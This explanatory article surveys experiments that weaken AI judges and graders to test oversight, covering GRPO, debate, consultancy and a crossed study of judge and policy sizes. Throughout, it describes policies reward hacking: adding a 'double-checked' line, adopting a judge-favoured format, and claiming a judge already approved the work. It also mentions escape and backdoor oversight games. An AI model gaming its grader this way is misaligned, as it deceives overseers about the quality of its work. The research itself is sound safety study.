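# Weakened AI judges and graders as a test of oversight quality

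## Why researchers weaken a grader, and what a weaker grader might get wrong

Language models learn partly from scores. A model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a short program that compares a final number with an answer key, or a second language model, usually called a judge, that reads the answer and gives a verdict. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score it receives is its reward.

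AI developers want to know how much graders' mistakes matter, especially for future work that no person will be able to check. One way to find out is to make a grader worse on purpose. Researchers pick a task with known right answers, train one copy of the policy on a good grader and another on a poor one, and compare the two. They keep the known answers out of training and use them to supply a reference grader, which is a stronger grader or exact check used only to measure how far the training grader went wrong.

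### How scores change a policy

Many of these experiments use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same question several times, say eight. The grader scores all eight answers, and the method compares each score with the average of the group. Answers above the average become more likely in future and answers below it become less likely. The size of the push, known as the advantage, is

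advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the grader gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and accepts three of the eight answers. The average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

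The GRPO formula has no term for whether an answer is true. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The policy is reward hacking when its score from the grader rises but the quality that the grader was meant to measure does not. To detect this, a researcher needs to track the policy's scores from both the training grader and the reference grader.

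### Work that nobody can check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others a person can't do but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. For still harder tasks, a person can't tell a good result from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reader could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

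Some superhuman work can still be checked by its outcome. A novice can't judge a champion's move in Go but can count the score at the end of the game. When there is no such outcome to check, testing the overseer directly is impossible almost by definition. To learn that the overseer wrongly approved a piece of code, someone must know that the code is bad, and anyone who knows that could have done the overseeing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the basic obstacles to scalable oversight, which is supervision that keeps working once models outperform their supervisors.

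In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this obstacle, called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea in detail. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or access to anything the experts have written. When the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts grade the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, and clinicians then judge the outcome. The non-experts are in the position all of humanity would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can tell them afterwards what they missed.

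Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own trial. They used multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts, and let participants talk to the model without retraining it. Some questions came from professional and university exams, and others were about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone. In each group of five participants, one person scored far above the other four without any help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories), and the researchers left both out of the results. Testing an overseer who already has the skill doesn't show what happens when the overseer lacks it, and the same is true of testing a "weak" judge that turns out to be good at the task.

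A natural next step is to replace the non-experts with a weaker language model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to save money and run experiments faster. Burns and colleagues had small models label data and trained much larger models on those labels. With these substitutions, researchers can run thousands of gradings in an afternoon. The substitutions also introduce the assumption that a small model falls short of a large one in roughly the way a person would fall short of a superhuman system.

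### Debate and consultancy

Weak judges often appear in experiments on two procedures meant to help them. The first is debate, which Irving and colleagues describe as a zero-sum game between two models. Each model answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge starts out knowing nothing about passport rules and only has to assess the last claim, which Alice cannot rebut. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and say the hypothesis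 may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one policy both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge votes eight times on whether each solution is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

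In consultancy, only one model argues. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. The consultant is randomly assigned one of two possible answers to defend, so it argues for the correct one half of the time. The judge questions it for as long as seems useful before deciding. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings supply the reward, and if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training produces answers that merely sound true. The random assignment is meant to test a worst case of this problem, in which the consultant has been told to defend the wrong answer.

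Consultancy may not be a fair comparison for debate, since Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that it is probably easy to beat when the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time. They also tested an open form, in which the consultant picks the side, to measure how much the procedure would amplify mistakes that the model already makes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also drops the forced advocacy, and compares debate both with a consultant who picks the side and with a judge who sees only the problem and the answer.

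### Ways to lower a grader's quality

In experimental design, a factor is something the experimenter varies on purpose, and its levels are the settings it takes. Grader quality is a factor with two levels, strong and weak, when two training runs share the same starting policy, questions and number of steps and differ only in the grader. Adding more levels gives a curve instead of a single difference. It also helps to vary the policy as a second factor. With only one policy, a weaker judge always means a wider capability gap (the difference in skill at the task between policy and judge), so researchers can't tell which of the two made the results worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, therefore trained policies of two sizes against judges of several sizes, so that some pairings have similar gaps but different judges.

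Researchers have lowered the level in at least five ways:

- They use a smaller model as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to score a larger Gemini policy, to imitate a future in which last year's model oversees the training of this year's.
- They forbid the judge to reason, so that it must give its verdict at once and can't write out any working.
- They hide part of the material. The judge in the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from four or six pixels. Later experiments hid a story or an article.
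- They take away tools or tests. A grader of computer code may have to read a program without running it, or may run it against too few test cases.
- They write a flaw in by hand. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, took an exact checker for arithmetic and altered it so that, for instance, any output containing a chosen word would pass.

These methods weaken a grader in very different ways. A judge who can't see the story lacks information that reasoning can't recover, while the reader of a million lines of code has all the information but can't follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues criticize earlier debate research, most of which relied on hidden text. They argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally also come from differences in skill and reasoning, because that is where superhuman systems will probably differ from people. At the other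 extreme, a grader with a programmed flaw is perfect except in one spot, and the experimenter knows exactly where it is.

### What "weaker" can mean

A grader's accuracy could drop from 95% to 80% because of any of four changes, which affect training differently.

A weakened grader may make more random errors, meaning mistakes unrelated to the content of the answer. A judge that gives different verdicts on the same text makes some of these errors. A policy can't learn to cause them, and averaging several votes, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues do, reduces them.

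A weaker grader may make more systematic errors, tied to a recognisable kind of answer, such as long answers or ones in a confident tone. Averaging its votes won't remove these errors, because the grader will make the same mistake on every vote. A policy that can produce that kind of answer can collect the reward for it.

A weaker grader may be too severe. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Such a grader is pessimistic, meaning that it scores answers below their true value on average, while an optimistic grader scores them above it. Severity wastes good answers and can slow learning badly, but it does not by itself reward wrong answers, so a judge could lose a lot of accuracy this way without becoming easier to exploit.

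A grader may instead be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, even with more votes, more time or a better prompt. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study were in this position before their debates began. They had not read the story, and in 91% of debates they gave each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%. This inability is the feature of superhuman tasks that weakened-grader experiments are meant to imitate.

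A quantity that Gupta and Joshi use, written J, helps to compare these cases:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Youden's J is 1 minus the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that the grader rejects) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). A perfect grader has J = 1. A harsh grader that rejects half of all right answers and every wrong one has J = 0.5, and right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average. A grader that accepts 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has J = 0. The policy then gets an average score of 0.7 however it answers, and if the grader's errors are random, theory predicts that the policy will drift without learning.

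The condition about randomness matters because an overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones still has to give a verdict, and will seldom choose at random. A person may instead go by how fluent or confident the answer sounds. The overseer's inability then leads to systematic errors that nobody is in a position to point out.

### Two graders with the same error rate

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Two graders mark the answers, and both accept every right one.

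Grader R accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 10%, at random. Of the 40 wrong answers it lets through about 4.

Grader S accepts any wrong answer that ends with a line claiming the author has double-checked the result, and it rejects all other wrong answers. At the start, 10% of the wrong answers happen to end that way, so S also accepts 4 wrong answers.

Training with the two graders reveals a difference that no summary statistic on this set of answers shows. Each has a false-positive rate of 10%, a J of 0.9 and an average score of 0.64.

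When the policy can't yet solve a question, it might give eight wrong answers, one of which ends with the double-checking line. S accepts only that one. The group average is 0.125, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The policy becomes slightly more likely to add the line. On the next hard question, perhaps two of the eight answers have it, and both earn a reward. Each such reward makes the line more likely, and adding a sentence is much easier than learning the mathematics. On questions the policy can solve, S gives 1 to both right answers and wrong answers with the line, so it doesn't favor the right ones.

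R also makes many mistakes on hard questions. In a group of eight wrong answers, there is a 57% chance that R accepts at least one, and any answer it accepts gets a large undeserved advantage. But the wrong answers R accepts have nothing in common, so their effects cancel over many questions. A wrong answer of any kind scores 0.1 on average and a right answer scores 1. If p is the share of right answers, the policy's expected score under R is 0.1 + 0.9p, which it can raise only by raising p. Under S, the score is p plus the share of answers that are wrong and contain the line, so the policy can improve its score by raising either share.

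| | Right | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either grader, at the start | 60 | 4 | 36 | 64 |
| R, after the policy learns to solve 20 more | 80 | 2 | 18 | 82 |
| S, after the policy learns to add the line | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The run graded by S ends with the higher score but no gain in accuracy. By then S accepts every answer in every group, so all the advantages are zero and the policy gets no further training signal from S. Accuracy could even fall after that, because the policy loses no reward when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one that includes the line.

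The example is simplified, and real runs may not reach the same extreme. If right answers are easy to find, the policy may learn to solve the problems before it produces the line often enough to learn to rely on it. Gupta and Joshi find that random error mostly slows learning, but can also lower the final accuracy when training time is limited. Still, both graders have counterparts in experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes training runs with the same 10% random false-positive rate as R, and Egashira and colleagues saw the false-positive rate of one systematically flawed checker rise to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps.

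By the end of training, the J of grader S has fallen from 0.9 to 0. It accepts every answer, right or wrong, so its verdicts are indistinguishable from those of a grader that could never tell the two apart. A plot of rising reward and flat accuracy looks the same for both graders, but the causes are very different. An engineer who notices the double-checking line can fix S in a minute by telling it to ignore the line. Nobody could do the same for an overseer of work that no person understands, because nobody would know which of the accepted answers were wrong.

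In discussing their own method, Burns and colleagues warned that the mistakes of today's weak models may differ in kind from those people will make when overseeing superhuman models. The same concern applies to every experiment that lowers a grader's quality and observes how the policy responds. A weakened grader might fail in the way an overseer of superhuman work would, or it might only make particular errors that a strong model can find and exploit.

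## Smaller judges paired with smaller and larger policies

The simplest way to make a grader worse is to use a smaller model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with reward models, which are graders that learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Human preferences cost too much to collect in bulk, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small grader and kept the 6-billion-parameter one as the reference grader.

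At first the reference score rose along with the training score. Later it fell, although the training score kept going up. For reinforcement learning, this formula fit the curves well:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the reference score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The value of α was about the same for every grader, while β decreased smoothly as grader size increased. The reference score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so with a smaller β, training can go on longer before the score starts to fall. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and makes the peak about 30% higher.

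The fall in the reference score is also a clue to the kind of errors the small graders made. Gao and colleagues showed that if the graders' scores were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the reference score would never fall as the training score rose. They attributed most of the fall to the policy producing answers unlike those in the graders' training data. In those answers, features such as length no longer went with quality.

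Gao and colleagues also compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion one, training both against a grader of only 12 million parameters. The reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and it lagged behind the training score by almost the same amount, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the grader's flaws sooner. A 3-billion-parameter grader gave similar results. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to actively manipulate a grader.

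### The gap account and the judge account

Wang distinguishes two accounts of what determines how fast and how deeply a policy fools its judge. In the gap account, it depends on the judge's skill relative to the policy's. A judge far ahead of its policy takes a long time to fool, while one that has fallen behind is fooled quickly. Kenton and colleagues, who trained a Gemini policy against a weaker Gemini judge, write that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In the judge account, it depends on the judge's own quality, regardless of the policy.

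The gap account has a mathematical model behind it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get away with something. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

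A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Evenly matched players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill in one role, though, and a generally capable model may not be good at both. In a debate game and a simulated AI escape, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, so the outcome depended mostly on the overseer. That looks more like the judge account. In a third game, where the Houdini had to hide a backdoor in a program, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at getting a working backdoor past the Guard. None of these games involved training against the overseer, so they don't show how quickly a policy learns to fool one.

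### A crossed design

With only one policy, a smaller judge is weaker both in itself and relative to that policy, so both accounts predict faster hacking. A crossed design pairs several policies with several judges. The researcher can then look for two pairings in which the judges differ in quality but lead their policies by similar margins. If the gap between judge and policy determines how fast hacking develops, both judges should resist it for about as long. A sharper comparison pairs a mediocre judge with a very weak policy and a good judge with a decent one. When the mediocre judge has the larger lead, the two accounts make opposite predictions about which judge will resist hacking longer.

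Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B), on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. After brief supervised training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and stayed frozen. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer. It then said whether the final answer was correct, without writing any working. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang then trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using eight answers to each of eight problems per step.

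Four measurements describe each cell:

- Judge AUC is the chance that the judge gives a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one, before reinforcement learning starts. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.
- The fooled fraction is the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible. A judge counts as accepting an answer when the score passes a threshold, which Wang set so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start. If the false-positive rate goes from 0.265 to 0.86, the fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.265) ÷ (1 − 0.265) = 0.81.
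- Onset is the training step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 (or 0.5, in another version) and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows.
- The plateau is the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

Wang measured the judge's lead over the policy as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). For the 3B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. A judge's AUC depends partly on which policy wrote the answers. The 1.5B Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.677 on the larger one's.

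### Twelve pairings

| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC | Judge's lead | Onset at 0.3 (steps) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14.0 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.29 | 17.0 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17.4 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 22.5 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.75 | 49.4 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 44.8 | 0.414 |
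| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 0.834 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.39 | 34.4 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.38 | 23.0 | 0.673 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.86 | 12.9 | 0.989 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.29 | 17.2 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 18.0 | 0.980 |

Within a family, the larger judge was more robust. Against the smaller policy, the plateaus for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen judges were 0.975, 0.816 and 0.374, respectively. Even the 7B judge accepted 47% of that policy's wrong answers by the end, up from 16% at the start.

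Across all 12 cells, judges with a higher AUC had lower plateaus (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The plateau's correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. This favours the judge account for the depth of hacking, but not decisively. For any one policy, the lead is the AUC on another scale minus a constant, so the two measures can rank cells differently only when the cells have different policies. With two policies and 12 cells, Wang could not formally show that AUC predicts the plateau or onset better than the lead does.

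The clearer evidence comes from two comparisons that Wang specified before running the 3B judge. In the first, the 3B judge led the smaller policy by 2.40, and the 7B judge led the larger policy by 1.49. The gap account predicts that the 3B judge should take at least as long to be fooled, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, against 90 for the 7B judge. Its plateau was also higher by 0.40. In the second, the 1.5B judge led the smaller policy by 1.76, and the 3B judge led the larger policy by 0.99. Again, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner (19 steps against 37) and to a greater extent.

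A judge has a smaller lead over the larger policy than over the smaller one, so under the gap account the larger policy should fool it sooner. In the table, however, the larger policy took longer to reach 0.3 with three of the four judges that faced both. Wang reports intervals for this difference only for the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, and only the 3B judge's interval excludes zero.

One result does favour the gap account. At the 0.5 threshold, the larger policy took about 90 steps to fool the 7B judge, while the smaller one took about 190. Under the rule Wang fixed in advance, this counted as an effect of policy size under a strong judge. Wang set that conclusion aside because the threshold is just above this judge's plateau, where small fluctuations determine whether a run crosses it, and because the difference disappears at a threshold of 0.3. That decision is reasonable, but Wang made it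 after seeing the results.

### Whether the policies learned any maths

Averaged over runs, none of the 12 cells gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on held-out problems, but the judges accepted many more of the answers to those problems. The 3B Qwen judge's acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%.

To test whether the judges were what limited improvement, Wang repeated the training with an exact answer check as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (interval 0.013 to 0.096), so it could learn something from a correct reward that it had not learned from the judges. The smaller policy's gain of 0.022 was not distinguishable from zero, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence that they graded badly. The weakest judges did make the smaller policy worse, however. Its accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the 1.5B Qwen judge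 and to 2% under the 1B OLMo judge, while it stayed at 32% under the exact check.

The accuracy of answers produced during training was misleading. Under the 3B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on those answers rose from 24% to 39%. But a model picks its words partly at random in training, whereas in the held-out test it always picked the likeliest word. Wang checked four of the cells in which training accuracy rose and found that the training answers had mostly become more like the model's first-choice answer, with no detectable change in how often that first choice was right.

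### What got past the judges

The wrong answers in these runs had no obvious trick like the stock phrase about double-checking in the earlier example of grader S. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that judges had accepted but the automatic check had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were about equally common among the wrong answers accepted by each Qwen judge, at 10 of 40 for the 1.5B, 12 of 40 for the 3B and 9 of 40 for the 7B. They should have been more common under the weaker judges if those judges simply failed to notice bad sums. In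 most cells the accepted wrong answers were also shorter than the rejected ones, so greater length does not explain why the judges accepted them.

The false-positive rate rose in every cell, in several of them to nearly 1, so the judges' errors can't have been random. The policies must have found some feature that the judges responded to, even if a reader can't identify it. The 3B Llama judge offers a partial clue. Under it, policies drifted towards ending with "The answer is", a common Llama style, and in one run the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one.

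If the policies had merely found one judge's quirks, their answers should not fool a different judge. Wang gave the 3B Llama model wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly carried over, with a fooled fraction of 0.05 for the smaller policy's answers and −0.18 for the larger one's. The negative value means that Llama accepted fewer of these answers than of the larger policy's original wrong answers. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges carried over better, at 0.07 to 0.36, though some of those that had fooled the 7B judge were correct answers that the automatic check had misread.

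*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found much stronger transfer. A 4B Qwen3 model graded its own GSM8K answers and trained on the verdicts, in a format that discouraged reasoning. It came to accept 94% of its answers when about 20% were right. After this training, an 8B Llama judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a 14B Qwen judge accepted 77%, up from 57%. The policy had apparently learned to make wrong answers plausible to many models.

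Zhou also tested whether the judge was unable to spot the errors. When prompted to recompute each answer, the 4B judge still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it had the skill to catch the errors but often didn't use it under the first prompt. In a coding task, the same instruction to answer first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because the smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

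Telling a judge to solve the problem first helps distinguish two kinds of weakness. A judge that improves was making avoidable errors, while one whose own answer is no better than the policy's is closer to an overseer of superhuman work. Wang did not try this instruction, and because those judges had to answer in a single word, some of their weakness may also have been avoidable.

### What else changes with size

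A smaller judge usually differs from a larger one in more than size. Among the 7B to 8B judges, Wang's plateaus against the smaller policy were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The 7B OLMo judge did slightly worse than a Qwen judge less than half its size. AUC doesn't explain the spread well either, since the Llama and OLMo judges had almost the same AUC (0.842 and 0.829). Even within the Llama and OLMo families, the small and large judges came from different releases, so training data and methods may have changed along with size.

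How closely a judge is related to the policy may also affect its grading. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers. Larger checkers were more accurate overall but often had higher false-positive rates, and strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that judges favour models that behave like them, even after controlling for accuracy. Wang's policies were both Qwen models, so this evidence suggests that the Qwen judges should have been at a disadvantage. The 7B Qwen judge still held out best, but the experiment can't show why.

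The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the kind of errors it makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to very hard questions with the reference answer in view. Accuracy was uniformly high, averaging 96.5%, but 81% of the errors were false positives (wrong answers marked correct) with a minimal prompt, compared with 52% with a long, detailed one. Switching models could change this share even more. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore give a policy very different opportunities to get wrong answers accepted. Wang used the same question for every judge, but put it into each model's own chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Setting a separate threshold for each cell evens out differences in leniency at the start of training, but not any effect of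 the template on which wrong answers a judge accepts.

Using models from a single family can remove the family problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, with Qwen3 judges from 0.6B to 14B and policies from 0.6B to 8B. The judges compared pairs of stories, and a 32B Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes served as the reference grader. With a 4B policy, the 14B judge was the best of those that gave a verdict without reasoning, so increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already larger than the policy. Even so, a larger judge is not necessarily safe. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes severe reward hacking by an 8B policy under a 14B judge that didn't reason.

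Some of Raychev and colleagues' results fit the gap account better than Wang's do. Under 4B judges that reasoned before their verdict, the 8B policy's reference score peaked around step 130, the 4B policy's around step 320, and the two smaller policies' near the end of training. The larger policies may have been quicker to exploit the judge. But under judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger policies reached higher scores.

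The reference grader is also harder to trust here than an answer key. In one cell, 94% of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. A human reader would surely have objected, but the reference grader may have missed the same flaws as the training judges, because it came from the same family and they had learned from its labels.

### A judge smaller than its policy

In 11 of Wang's 12 cells, the judge was at least as large as the policy. Only the remaining cell, with a 0.6B judge and a 1.5B policy, approximates oversight of superhuman work, where the judge would be smaller than the policy. Wang compared this cell with one that paired the same policy with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. The smaller judge failed after 18 steps and the larger one after 17, so there was no sign that the size gap had an effect.

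The comparison is weak for several reasons. The 0.6B judge was a Qwen3 model with a different chat template, so size, family and template all changed at once. It was also hardly less skilled than its policy: it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, compared with the policy's 61%, and its AUC was slightly higher than the 1.5B judge's. Finally, the fooled fraction for the 1.5B judge had already plateaued at 0.965. Because that fraction can't exceed 1, a worse judge could have scored at most 0.035 higher, so the experiment could not have detected a more severe failure.

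Wang first wanted to use a 0.5B judge from the policy's own family, which would have kept the model family constant. But the study required judges to have an AUC of at least 0.60, and this one scored 0.581. A 1B Llama judge also fell short. Gao and colleagues likewise left out their two smallest reward models, which did little better than chance. Of all the graders in these studies, the excluded ones are most like an overseer of work that nobody can check, though it makes sense not to spend computing time on graders that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

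## A judge stopped from reasoning: Google DeepMind's debate training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took away a judge's reasoning while testing whether debate can stop a policy from fooling its judge. With this method, the same model does the grading before and after the change, whereas swapping a large judge for a small one often changes the model family, training data and chat template too.

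Google DeepMind trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen. On its own, it solved 65.6% of the training set and 66.7% of the held-out set. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

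*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported a benefit from training debaters. But its debaters were given two answers to a reading-comprehension question and had to defend the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues' policy writes its own answers, so they could measure whether training improves the answers as well as the judge's verdicts.

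### Answer, critique and rebuttal

In the simplest procedure, the policy reasons in private and then writes a visible solution. The judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour the solver.

Debate adds a short critique, which the judge reads before voting. The same policy writes the critique under a different prompt, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. In a longer version, the solver also writes a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as the solution.

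Each problem trains the policy on only one of these turns. A program picks the turn at random, generates the earlier turns once, and samples several versions of the chosen turn. It plays each version through to a verdict and then updates the policy. The policy therefore gets less training on the solver's first answer in the longer procedures.

| Procedure | What the judge reads besides the problem | Share of problems that train the first answer |
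|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Solution | All |
| Answer and critique | Solution, critique | About half |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | Solution, critique, rebuttal | About a third |

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained a policy with an exact answer check. The other runs never used the answer key for training.

In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They don't mind much if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead to more accurate solutions.

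### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues track the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Like Youden's J, MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

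Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Later, the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.92 although the policy is no better, and the MCC has dropped to 0.29. Accuracy would make this look less serious, since it falls only from 84% to 74%, and a judge that accepted everything would be 70% accurate.

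Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as a sign of reward hacking. The judge is frozen, so its MCC can change only because the text it reads changes. But MCC could also fall without reward hacking, because once the policy can solve the easier problems, its remaining errors may be subtler and harder to grade. It therefore helps to check the reward and the policy's accuracy too. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, subtler errors alone can't explain the lower MCC.

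### What happened under the standard judge

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC kept falling, and the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 0.747 with a critic, 0.726 without one and 0.773 with the exact check. Debate recovered (0.747 − 0.726) ÷ (0.773 − 0.726), or about 45%, of what the policy lost by training on a judge's verdicts rather than the exact check. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also had only one run with the exact check, so the 45% is rough. They think the lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without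 an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The policy trained without a critic learned to write as if the judge or an opponent had already approved its work. This behaviour appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The policy also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

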